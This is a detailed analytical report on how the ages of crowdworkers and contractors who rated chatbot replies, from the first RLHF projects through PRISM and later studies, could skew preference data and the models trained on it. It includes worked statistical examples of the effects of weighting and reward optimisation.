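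Prolific has no representative samples outside the US and the UK. More than half of PRISM's participants, 773 of 1,500, came from studies in other countries. Kirk and colleagues balanced most of those studies by gender, but not by age.

### Older people on Prolific and older people elsewhere

Even a sample with the right number of people over 65 includes only those who have signed up to a research website. *Recruiting older adult participants through crowdsourcing platforms* (2022) recruited 97 people aged 65 and over from Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Participants from the two sites were similar in demographics, technology use and reasons for taking part, which were mainly interest in the topic and payment. Recruitment was more efficient on Prolific. The study concludes that the sites can supply older adults quickly and cheaply, but mostly healthy, well-educated ones who use a lot of technology.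 The study was small and did not compare its participants with older people in general.

Tang and colleagues did make that comparison. They measured the gap between two sets of answers by total variation distance:

distance = ½ × the sum of the differences between the two groups' shares for each answer, ignoring minus signs

On one factual question about privacy, 62.6% of Pew's respondents answered correctly, 9.3% incorrectly, and 28.2% were not sure. Among Prolific participants recruited without age quotas, the figures were 86.6%, 2.8% and 10.6%. Half the sum of the differences (24.0, 6.5 and 17.6 points) is about 24 points, or 0.24, which means that roughly a quarter of one group would have to change their answers for the two groups to match.

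On the factual questions, the average distance between the answers of Prolific and Pew respondents was 0.15 for people aged 18 to 29. For those aged 50 and over, it was 0.28 in Prolific's representative sample and 0.32 in the sample without age quotas. The older Prolific participants knew more about online privacy and security and used more technology than other Americans their age, so an age quota would not have made them typical.

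Some of that gap may have other causes. Pew surveyed people in June 2019, before the pandemic moved more of life online. It also lends tablets to panel members who have no internet access, and who could hardly be on Prolific. The over-50s on Prolific were also younger. About 29% of those in the representative sample were 65 or over, compared with 43% of Pew's over-50s.

The results were better for opinion questions. Across the whole representative sample, the average distance was only 0.05 for questions such as how much people trusted companies with their data, and 0.07 for questions about what privacy rights people should have. Rating a chatbot's reply may be more like giving an opinion than answering a quiz, though a rater who knows the subject could notice errors that others would miss.

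Opinions about AI itself matched less well. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares two samples that answered the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in November and December 2024. One had 1,510 US adults from Prolific's representative option. The other had 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos and similar panels, with quotas for education, income and region as well as age, sex and ethnicity. In both samples, the share of people aged 55 or over was close to the census figure of 38.0% of US adults.

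| | Ipsos and similar panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 and over | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Average politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Had held a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Worked with AI | 19% | 31% |
| None of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |

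After weighting both samples to the census, the researchers still found statistically significant differences on 82% of the survey's questions. Prolific participants showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. They were also less likely to support a ban on developing sentient AI (57%, compared with 66% of the other sample).

The researchers then estimated how much of each gap was due to differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. Age explained very little, as expected, since the samples had nearly the same age mix. For moral concern, the measured characteristics together explained 4.3% of the gap, and unmeasured ones explained the rest. A developer could not make one sample's answers match the other's by weighting for age, or even for previous use of AI.

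The comparison shows that two samples with similar ages can disagree. It does not show which is closer to the truth, because Ipsos and its partners also recruited from opt-in panels. The published figures also do not separate older from younger participants. Because the two samples had nearly equal age mixes, a gap as large as 29% against 64% must exist within at least some age groups, but it could be mainly among the young.

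UK samples can also be politically unrepresentative. The sample in *The AI's Poker Face* matched the population almost perfectly on age, but 49.2% of participants supported Labour, which won 34.5% of the vote at the 2024 general election by the study's figures.

Age quotas also miss differences in health. Ichijo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Failure to account for psychiatric symptoms*, compared national surveys with 43,094 UK volunteers for psychology studies, recruited before the pandemic from several sources, including Prolific. Of the volunteers, 69.4% reported average or high mental well-being, compared with 79.6% and 84.3% in two national surveys. The gap remained when the analysis took age into account. But the study covered only people aged 18 to 64 and did not report Prolific's participants separately, so it is weak evidence about older people on Prolific.

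### Stated ages and AI-written answers

All these age figures depend on people giving their age correctly. Prolific uses an outside company to verify participants' identities, which it says is to make sure that each one is a unique, real person. For a representative sample, it uses the date of birth in participants' screening answers to decide who is eligible.

Prolific profile answers can be wrong or out of date. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues admitted only people whose profiles gave the same country of birth and residence. When they asked again in their survey, 179 participants (12%) gave two different countries. A date of birth does not change, so errors in age are probably rarer, but researchers should still ask for such details a second time.

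A few false ages can distort results for a small group. Suppose 20 people in a sample of 1,000 are 65 or over, about the share that Tang and colleagues found without age quotas. If 1% of the other 980 wrongly say they are 65 or over, about ten younger people will be counted with the 20 older ones and make up a third of the apparent group. The same error rate would hardly affect a group of 450 people under 30.

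Careless and automated answers are a related problem because they also come with a stated age, and some platforms get far more of them than others. Tang and colleagues asked participants to define "digital privacy" in their own words. On Mechanical Turk, 39.1% of the replies were irrelevant, meaningless or copied. The 1,600 Prolific participants gave seven such replies.

Researchers disagree about how much AI has since contaminated online surveys. Westwood and Frederick argued in 2026 that the problem is "real and substantial", but Rothschild and colleagues questioned their evidence. Sehgal and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and others of several survey providers. It found that AI agents working without a human made up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

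Their own study covers only Prolific, and only people who consult a chatbot while doing a task themselves. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 participants who used it weekly, and matched the times of the chats to 712,930 Prolific submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions. Most participants (68%) had used it for a study at least once, but the heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the cases. In more than half of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT helped with a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation.

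At that rate, AI help would do little to blur the difference between older and younger raters in a large dataset, but one heavy user could affect the results for a group of 20. Actual use could be higher, because the researchers could not see other chatbots, which three-quarters of the participants also used. It could be lower across Prolific as a whole, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users. About 31 of those users (7.6%) were 55 or over, too few to establish how often older participants have a chatbot answer for them.

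## The first chatbot raters, 2020 to 2022, and how their ages affect a trained model

Surveys of Mechanical Turk and Prolific show who could have taken a rating task. A few of the research teams that first trained language models on human preferences asked their own raters their ages. Kirk and colleagues compiled the answers from five projects, and the original papers include details that change what some of the figures mean.

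### Five projects and their raters

In the earliest of the five studies, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, not a chatbot. They collected preference labels, trained a reward model on them, and used the reward model to train the summariser further, a method that chatbot developers later adopted. They hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. Twenty-one raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey.

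*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used the same method to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test had candidates flag sensitive text, rank replies and write answers to delicate requests. The researchers wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups, but "for legal reasons" they could not hire on demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Nineteen contractors answered a survey, and 22% of them were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

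For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started with US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They reviewed the most prolific ones and chose a list of "select" workers based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. With freelancers from Upwork, who made up roughly half, the list came to about 30 people, 28 of whom answered a survey.

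*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger group at Anthropic who tried to make a model behave badly and then picked the more harmful of two replies. The group had 324 US workers, 307 mainly from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, and 115 of them gave demographic details. Bai and colleagues also report a survey of 115 "general" workers, and the number in each age group matches the red-teaming survey, so the two papers appear to describe the same survey. The two Anthropic rows in the table below are therefore parts of one workforce, and the red-teaming labels were used to train Bai and colleagues' models.

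The largest group worked for Glaese and colleagues (2022), who trained the chatbot Sparrow at DeepMind. According to Kirk and colleagues, the study's 533 survey respondents all lived in the UK and had a university degree.

| Project | Survey answers | Under 35 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | 43–67% | 24–57% | 0–9.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 | 73.7% | 21.1% | 5.3% |
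| Bai and colleagues, select workers | 28 | 46.4% | 53.6% | 0% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 115 | 25.2% | 57.4% | 15.7% |
| Glaese and colleagues | 533 | 48% | 40% | 12% |

The first row gives ranges because Stiennon and colleagues grouped ages into ten-year bands starting at 20. Two of their 21 raters were in their fifties and none were 60 or over. Kirk and colleagues count those two people in the row for ages 55 to 64, which gives 9.5%, but both could have been under 55.

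People aged 55 or over make up 38% to 39% of adults in the home countries of the red-teaming and British groups. Their share of the red-teaming group was about 0.4 times that figure, and their share of the British group was about 0.3 times. The shortage was worse among those 65 or over, who made up about 18 of the 716 people in the five surveys. Nearly all of them were in the British group.

A sixth project had a similar age mix. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) report that 34% of the US raters who labelled replies for safety were aged 25 to 34, and 15% were 55 or over. They say the excess of 25- to 34-year-olds was to be expected given how they recruited raters.

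Three of the groups were very small. The 5.3% in Ouyang and colleagues' survey represents one person, and about half of the contractors did not answer, so their true share of older raters could have been several times higher. The select workers' 0% is more reliable because nearly everyone on the list answered. It is also unlikely to be due to chance, since fewer than one in 500,000 random samples of 28 US adults would include nobody aged 55 or over.

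The InstructGPT raters were the youngest of the five groups, probably partly because of where they lived. The populations of Bangladesh and the Philippines are much younger than that of the United States. Mechanical Turk's workforce had similarly become younger when more of its workers were Indian.

### How much of the data each group supplied

Kirk and colleagues write that the 28 select workers contributed more than 80% of the feedback. According to Bai and colleagues, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers began compiling their list. The two groups must overlap, but the paper does not equate them.

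The select workers received the high-priority tasks, while the general workers worked less regularly and mainly did red teaming. The project collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. What the model learned about helpfulness therefore probably came mostly from people under 55, while what it learned about harm depended more on the general workers, about one in six of whom were 55 or older.

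Nobody can check this against the labels, because Ganguli and colleagues collected ages anonymously. They say this left them unable to study whether demographics affected the attacks. About 50 of their workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and those 50 could have been older or younger than the rest.

Raters influenced these models by writing text as well as by choosing between replies. Before any comparisons took place, OpenAI's contractors wrote example replies for the model to imitate. Anthropic's workers wrote the messages that began each conversation, so their interests partly determined which subjects the reward model learned about. OpenAI instead took most of the requests for its comparisons from customers, who had joined through a waiting list that began with the company's own employees.

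Less information is available about the raters for later models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers disclose about their training data, found no further information from OpenAI about raters for GPT-4 and later work.

### How two age groups become one score

Bai and colleagues gave every comparison equal weight in training, regardless of who made it. Each age group's total weight therefore equalled its share of the comparisons.

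Suppose that many comparisons offer the same kind of choice, such as a brisk list (A) or a longer, warmer reply (B). Let w be the share of labels that come from older raters, and let W be the share of older people in the reference population. Younger people choose A at rate y and older people choose it at rate o. Then:

rate in the labels = (1 − w) × y + w × o

rate in the population = (1 − W) × y + W × o

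Subtracting the second line from the first gives the error:

error = (W − w) × (y − o)

The first bracket is the shortage of older raters, and the second is the difference between the age groups' preferences. If either is zero, the error is zero, so a workforce with no older raters would still give the right answer to a question on which the generations agree. The error cannot exceed the shortage, because two preference rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points.

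In an invented example, younger raters choose A 60% of the time and older raters choose it 30% of the time. Older people supply 12% of the labels but make up 40% of the population.

| | Labels, 12% older | Population, 40% older |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which A wins | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Bradley–Terry score of A minus score of B | +0.26 | −0.08 |

The error is 0.28 × 0.30, or 8.4 percentage points, which is enough that A wins among the raters but narrowly loses in the population. The winner changes when older people's share of the labels, w, passes one third, where 0.6 − 0.3w equals 0.5.

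Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the second row of the table. The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so ln(0.564 ÷ 0.436) is +0.26 and ln(0.48 ÷ 0.52) is −0.08. A reward model trained on these labels would score brisk lists above warmer replies, and one trained on the population's choices would do the opposite.

Most disagreements between age groups would not change which reply wins. If 80% of younger people and 60% of older people preferred reply A, then A would win 77.6% of the time in the labels and 72% in the population. The score gap would be too large, at 1.24 instead of 0.94, but A would win with any mix of ages. The winner can change only if most younger people prefer one reply and most older people prefer the other.

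The error for a real project depends on how much preferences differ between age groups. With US adults as the reference population, a 10-point difference between older and younger raters would move the result by about 2.2 points given the red-teaming group's ages, and by about 3.8 points given the select workers' ages. Errors of that size matter only for close choices, which are common when a developer compares two good replies. Experiments are needed to show whether older and younger raters differ by 10 points, or at all.

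### From a small gap in score to a large change in behaviour

The flip matters more once training begins, because a chatbot does not have to give each reply in proportion to its support. Ouyang and colleagues rewarded their model for high-scoring replies and penalised it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The strength of the penalty, β, was 0.02. If training reached the exact optimum of that trade-off, then, leaving aside other parts of the procedure:

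new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, the skewed labels' gap of +0.26 would raise the odds to several hundred thousand to one in favour of A. The population's gap of −0.08 would make them about 55 to one in favour of B. If β were 1, the model would give A 56.4% of the time, the same as A's share of the labels. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and a reward model rarely isolates a single feature of a reply, but the calculation shows how 56% support among raters can become near-certainty in a chatbot.

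Early labels can also limit what later raters see. For some of their data, Ganguli and colleagues had a model draft 16 replies and showed raters only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful. Suppose the same procedure were used in the invented example, with half of all drafts being brisk lists and the reward model always scoring them higher. Raters would see two brisk lists unless at least 15 of the 16 drafts were of the other kind, and the chance of that is about one in 3,900. Older raters who joined at that stage could hardly ever choose the kind of reply they preferred.

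Kirk and colleagues used their PRISM ratings to test what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their US and UK samples, let each group pick its favourite of 21 existing models, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. Projects with 20 or 30 raters may have the same problem, whatever the raters' ages, although choosing among finished models is different from training one.

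The experiment also included groups of 100 drawn only from men, only from white people, or only from people aged 45 and over. These groups tended to make worse choices for the people they left out. In the United States, groups of white participants chose models that did better for the population as a whole than those chosen by representative groups, but worse for people who were not white. A developer who checked only average satisfaction could miss a similar loss among older users.

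### What weighting can repair

A developer who knows each rater's age can correct for an unrepresentative mix of ages after collecting the labels. This method, called post-stratification, gives each age group a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In training, the developer would multiply each label's contribution by the weight for the rater's age group.

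In an invented example, 1,000 raters give one label each, and 120 of them are older, while the target share of older raters is 40%. Each older rater gets a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.12, or 3.33, and each younger rater gets 0.60 ÷ 0.88, or 0.68. These weights move the result from 56.4% to the correct 48%, apart from chance error.

The cost is lost precision, because much of the result now depends on 120 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

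effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,742, so the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,742, or about 574. The developer has paid for 1,000 raters but gets a result about as precise as one from 574 equally weighted raters. For a result near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 3.1 percentage points to 4.1.

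The noise that weighting adds is worth accepting when weighting removes an error of 8.4 points, but not when the age groups barely differ. In this example, weighting lowers the expected squared error only if older and younger people differ by more than about five points. Below that, it adds more error through noise than it removes by correcting the skew. The threshold falls as the number of raters grows, to about half a point with 100,000. Extra labels from the same people help less, because one person's labels tend to reflect that person's tastes.

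The early projects had too few older raters for weighting by age to work well. Only two of the 113 people who gave Ganguli and colleagues their age were 65 or over. Weighting the sample to match the US adult population of 2020 would multiply the weight of each by about 12 and reduce the effective sample size to about 35. The select group had nobody aged 55 or over, so weighting could not represent that age group. The surveys were also anonymous, so the researchers could not have attached weights to individual labels.

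Weighting also cannot supply opinions that no rater holds. Suppose 1% of older people have a particular need, such as replies that work well with a hearing aid's speech mode. A random group of 120 older people has a 30% chance of including none of them, and a group of 400 has a 2% chance. The real chance could be higher, since older people who sign up for online work tend to be unusually comfortable with technology. Weighting cannot address either problem, but hiring more older raters from more places can.

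### Do written instructions make a rater's age irrelevant?

One objection is that raters are supposed to follow developers' instructions rather than express their own tastes. A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who conscientiously apply the same rule should choose the same reply.

The early OpenAI projects fit this description fairly well. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters a list of qualities to look for in a summary, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post. They trained the raters on shared examples, showed them where they had disagreed with others, and held office hours. Ouyang and colleagues defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" for their raters and answered their questions in a chat room. They acknowledge that the model was learning their own preferences as well as the raters'.

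"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback", the InstructGPT paper, also gives evidence that individual raters mattered little. OpenAI's researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. In a separate test, newly hired raters who had produced no training data also strongly preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the older GPT-3.

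But those new raters came from the same firms, so the test shows only that the preferences carried over to other people of the kind OpenAI had hired. Retired people were probably as rare among the new raters as among the original ones, so the test cannot show whether the preferences would carry over to them.

Instructions also left plenty of room for judgement. Raters on the OpenAI projects agreed with each other 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for two people guessing at random. If every comparison were equally difficult, 73% agreement would mean that a typical rater sided with the majority about 84% of the time. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to settle borderline cases by asking themselves which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and a rater's age could well affect that choice.

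Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying is unhelpful, but largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Raters and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, against about 73% in Stiennon and colleagues' project. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers and the original worker rated how far an attack had succeeded, their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

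These differences fit the idea that instructions make raters more alike, but they do not prove it. The choice of raters could explain some of the higher agreement, because Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest-performing raters and Ouyang and colleagues selected people who agreed with them. Task difficulty could also explain some of it, because judging a summary against a post is easier than choosing between two replies in a long conversation. Bai and colleagues noticed that agreement fell as conversations became more sophisticated.

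There is a more basic difficulty with using agreement as evidence about age. If two raters are drawn at random from a large pool, the chance that they agree on a comparison is:

chance of agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

where r is the rate at which the whole pool chooses A. In the invented example r is 56.4%, which gives 50.8%. The figure would be exactly the same if older and younger raters had identical preferences and each chose A 56.4% of the time. The overall agreement rate therefore contains no information about whether the age groups differ.

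Comparing how often raters agree within and across age groups would reveal the difference. In the example, two younger raters agree 52% of the time, two older raters 58%, and a younger and an older rater only 46%. To measure this, a project would need to record raters' ages alongside their labels and give the same comparisons to several people. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible.

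The objection that raters only follow instructions is strongest when the instructions settle which reply is better, such as when one contains a factual error. For tone, length and offensiveness, the developer relies on the rater's sense of what people want, so the objection is weakest there. Even if the instructions were complete, the same question about age would apply to the people who wrote them.

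### When an AI model supplies the labels

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI model reads two replies and picks one, which is much cheaper than paying a person to do it. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2024 that the cost and complexity of collecting human feedback encouraged researchers to simulate people with language models, and that the use of synthetic data was growing.

Developers disclose so little about where their labels come from that it is hard to tell how far this had gone by 2026. Even labels sold as human may be AI-generated, since some Mechanical Turk workers were already passing their tasks to AI models in 2023.

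An AI judge learns from text that people wrote and usually from earlier preference labels, and it follows a written instruction or constitution. If those labels came mostly from younger people, the judge can reproduce their preferences in a new dataset that has no human raters whose ages could be surveyed.

An AI judge can also exaggerate the skew in the labels it learns from. Suppose a judge trained on the skewed labels in the invented example learns that brisk lists are slightly better, and always picks the higher-scoring reply. It would choose A in every comparison, although the human labels favoured A in only 56.4% of them. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn a far larger gap, and the data would no longer include the minority preference for B. A developer can avoid some of this by having the judge report its confidence, or choose at random in proportion to it. That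 would preserve the 56.4% and the original error in it.

More labels from the same model could cover more requests, but they would not represent more people. The developer also cannot apply age quotas or weights without asking the model to imitate people of different ages, which introduces errors of its own. When Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort participants' descriptions of their ethnicity, it classified people who had written "american" as white, and the researchers had to correct the results by hand.

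Human raters are still useful for checking the judge, and Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM for this. A developer could compare the judge's choices with those of people under 35, and separately with those of people over 55. An overall match with a group like the InstructGPT raters would be weak evidence that the judge agrees with older users, since only one of the 19 raters who gave their age was over 54.

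## Studies of whether younger and older raters judge differently, 2018 to 2026

A shortage of older raters changes preference data only if older and younger people judge differently. Researchers have gathered evidence on this since 2018, first from people labelling short texts and later from people talking to chatbots. Most recorded age as one trait among several, and one of the most cited datasets has no young raters.

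### Labelling studies, 2018 to 2023

Few text datasets include their raters' ages. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) brings together five that do, all with raters in the United States. The earliest comes from *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz and colleagues, 2018), whose raters judged how positive or negative tweets were. Two come from POPQUORN (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), one on how offensive Reddit comments are and the other on how polite emails are. The other two are MINT (2023), on the intimacy of tweets, and DICES (2023), on the safety of conversations between people and an AI.

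| Dataset | What raters judged | Texts | Raters | Labels | Age information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Díaz and colleagues | Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | Over-50s only |
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | Age bands |
| POPQUORN | Politeness | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | Age bands |
| MINT | Intimacy | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | Age bands |
| DICES | Safety | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | Generations |

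Later papers cite Díaz and colleagues as evidence that a rater's background affects labels. But as Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Díaz and colleagues recruited only people over 50. Their data can be used to compare how 55-year-olds and 80-year-olds judge tweets, but not to compare either group with 25-year-olds.

POPQUORN includes younger adults because Pei and Jurgens used quotas to approximate the US population. Orlikowski and colleagues cite it as evidence that background affects labels even in general samples, not only when a text concerns the rater's own group. Each Reddit comment has about nine ratings, of which perhaps two or three would come from people over 60. That is enough to compare age groups across hundreds of comments, but too few to show whether older people disagreed about any particular comment.

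In DICES, by contrast, nearly every rater judged every conversation, so differences between generations cannot come from their having seen different material. Each conversation has about 103 ratings, but all 36,050 labels come from only 104 people. If the rate at which individuals call conversations unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, comparing two generations of 35 people each would give a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference, and a real gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Adding conversations would hardly narrow that margin.

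### What older people talked about in PRISM

Researchers choose the texts in labelling studies, but Kirk and colleagues let participants choose their own subjects for PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Of the 1,500 people who filled in the opening survey, 1,396 went on to the conversations.

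Half of the 1,500 participants were under 35. 303 were 55 or over, including 106 aged 65 or over, far more than in the early chatbot projects.

Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics by similarity of meaning, though roughly three in ten messages fitted none. They estimated how the chance of a participant raising each topic varied with age, holding constant gender, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and the type of conversation. People aged 55 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 24 to discuss elections and ask for travel recommendations, and less likely to discuss relationships or looking for work.

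These differences are real but modest. Of 638 comparisons between demographic groups, 73 passed a strict significance test, compared with about six expected by chance. But all the measured characteristics together explained on average 3% of the variation in who raised a topic, and at most 11%. The analysis did not control for employment, so retirement may explain much of older people's lack of interest in job hunting.

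Differences in the topics that younger and older people discuss can affect a chatbot even if the two groups agree about every reply. A reward model trained mainly on younger people's conversations would have many examples about job applications and fewer about elections, so its scores for replies about elections would depend more on what it had learned from other subjects.

Individual raters in PRISM also differed widely. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases, mostly greetings, in which two or more participants had rated an identical reply to an identical message. The highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average, on a scale of 1 to 100. When one person rated the same reply more than once, the ratings differed by only about 6 points. Eight people who said hello and got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave it scores from 21 to 100. With so much variation between individuals,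 an age difference of a few points would be hard to detect without many raters.

### When people aged 45 and over choose the model

The most direct test of age in PRISM is part of the experiment in which a small group picks one chatbot for everybody. Kirk and colleagues drew 100 people at random, allowing repeats, from the US participants aged 45 and over. They found the model this group rated highest on average, then looked at how participants under 45 had rated it. They repeated this many times and compared the results with the choices of 100 people drawn from the whole US sample.

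In the UK sample, too, narrow groups tended to make worse choices for the people they left out. Kirk and colleagues' summary gives men and white participants as examples, with no separate figure for the loss to people under 45. The finding therefore supports a general worry about narrow groups more firmly than any particular claim about age.

The experiment also tests the less useful direction. Paid rater pools are short of older people, so a developer would want to know what happens when people under 45 choose for those over 45, but no group in the experiment did this. It also cannot separate differences in taste from differences in topic. If older participants asked more about elections, they may have picked a model that handled elections well, and younger people with the same questions might have picked it too.

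Whichever model was chosen, most people of any age would have preferred another at least some of the time. The most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others.

### Predicting one person's judgement

If a rater's background matters much, knowing it should help to predict how they will label a text. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by training four versions of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, on the five labelling datasets. The first version was given only the text. The second was also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, the third was given the text and an ID number unique to the rater, and the fourth was given all of these.

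They first tested how well the models predicted the labels that raters from the training data would give new texts. Demographic details helped a little and the rater's ID number helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no further difference. The researchers then tested the models on raters who were not in the training data, for whom an ID is useless and only general patterns could help. The model given demographics did barely better than the one given only the text.

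In the first test, the model had learned to recognise individual raters and had learned little about age groups. Its small gain came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so that "Asian, 40 to 44, a man, a graduate degree" worked as an ID number. The details gave no consistent benefit for raters who shared a profile with many others.

The study by Orlikowski and colleagues is the strongest evidence that age explains little, but it has limits. It tested four traits together, so the result does not isolate age. Díaz and colleagues' raters, who supplied 41% of the labels, were all over 50, so a model could not learn a contrast between young and old from that part of the data. A training set with about a hundred raters, as in DICES, also gives a model few examples of any age group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Fleisig and others (2023),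 in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

A second relevant study, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025), compared raters by gender, race and education, but not by age. It had three AI models label four datasets and checked which human raters they agreed with. The chance of agreement with any of these groups stayed between 46% and 55%, and the group the models agreed with more often changed with the dataset. They agreed more often with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but with non-white raters in one of the datasets on toxicity.

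How much the human raters disagreed about a text was a far better predictor of whether a model agreed with them. This is partly because a model can agree with only five of ten people who split evenly over whether a comment is toxic, but with nine of them if they split nine to one. Brown and colleagues conclude that AI labelling poses no substantial risk of under-representing particular groups, but for age they are extrapolating from other traits.

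### Tuning a chatbot to one person

If people's tastes differ widely, a chatbot trained on one person's ratings should please that person more than one trained on everybody's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, who returned in 2025. Each talked to four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second had further training on all the PRISM ratings pooled, and the third had the same training plus a component fitted to the participant's own ratings from 2023. The fourth had a written description of the participant in its instructions.

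Pooled training raised the average rating by 4.3 points out of 100 over the ordinary model, and individual tuning raised it by 5.8, a direct difference of 1.46 points between the two versions. Pooled training, which did not take into account who the user was, therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement seen with individual tuning.

Models given written descriptions of their users did worse than models with no personalisation. Some participants got a version whose instructions contained only their demographic details, including age, gender and employment, and it averaged 52 points, compared with 65 for the individually tuned model. Much of the disadvantage of written descriptions disappeared when the researchers allowed for reply length, because those models wrote shorter replies and participants preferred longer ones. The result still gives no evidence that telling a chatbot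 a user's age is a good way to please that user.

The average gain of 1.46 points may not be a ceiling on what age could contribute, even though a person's own ratings should reflect their age along with everything else. Participants had held only about five conversations each in 2023, which may be too few for a model to learn someone's tastes. The gain could also have been larger than average among people whose preferences were rare in the pool.

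Most importantly, the pool was already diverse and included many older people, so the small gain from individual tuning does not show that a pool of twenty-somethings would have served older people equally well. To test that, researchers would have to train one model on younger people's ratings and another on everyone's, then ask older people to compare them. PRISM-X did not include that comparison.

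### Why a weak predictor can still move an average

Age could be nearly useless for predicting one person's label and still change the result of a whole dataset. Suppose younger people choose reply A 55% of the time and older people choose it 45% of the time, in a population with equal numbers of each. Without knowing a person's age, a guess about their choice would be right 50% of the time. With it, the guess would be right 55% of the time. Statisticians measure how much a trait explains like this:

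share of variation explained = s × (1 − s) × d² ÷ (p × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of older people, p is the overall rate at which people choose A, and d is the difference in that rate between the two age groups. If s is 0.5, d is 0.1 and p is 0.5, age explains 1% of the variation in choices. The other 99% comes from differences between people of the same age and from inconsistency in each person's choices.

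A developer who hired only younger people would record 55% support for A when the true figure was 50%. Hiring thousands of them would largely cancel out individual differences, but not a difference shared by the whole age group. With 1,000 people in each age group giving one label each, the margin of error on the 10-point gap between the groups would be about 4 points, so a researcher could easily detect the gap.

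Knowing a person's age does not always help in guessing their preference. If 80% of younger people and 60% of older people prefer A, the best guess for anyone is A. A test that counts correct guesses would therefore show no benefit from knowing age, despite the 20-point difference between the groups.

The pattern is similar for race. Occhipinti and colleagues analysed three of the five tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues used, and found that Black raters scored Reddit comments as more offensive than the average rater did, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. There were few Black raters, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Women's average score was almost the same as the overall average. A trait can therefore visibly affect a group's average even in data where demographics hardly help to predict a new rater's labels.

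The failure to predict individuals' judgements from their age neither proves nor rules out differences between age groups. It therefore need not contradict HUMAINE, a 2026 study in which age divided chatbot preferences more than ethnicity or politics did. Inferring individual preferences from group averages is also a common mistake. An average difference of 10 points between the old and the young would be very little help in predicting what a particular 70-year-old wants.

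### Signs of age in finished models

Another approach is to test whose judgements a finished model resembles. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of US demographic groups. They named people aged 65 and over among the groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly.

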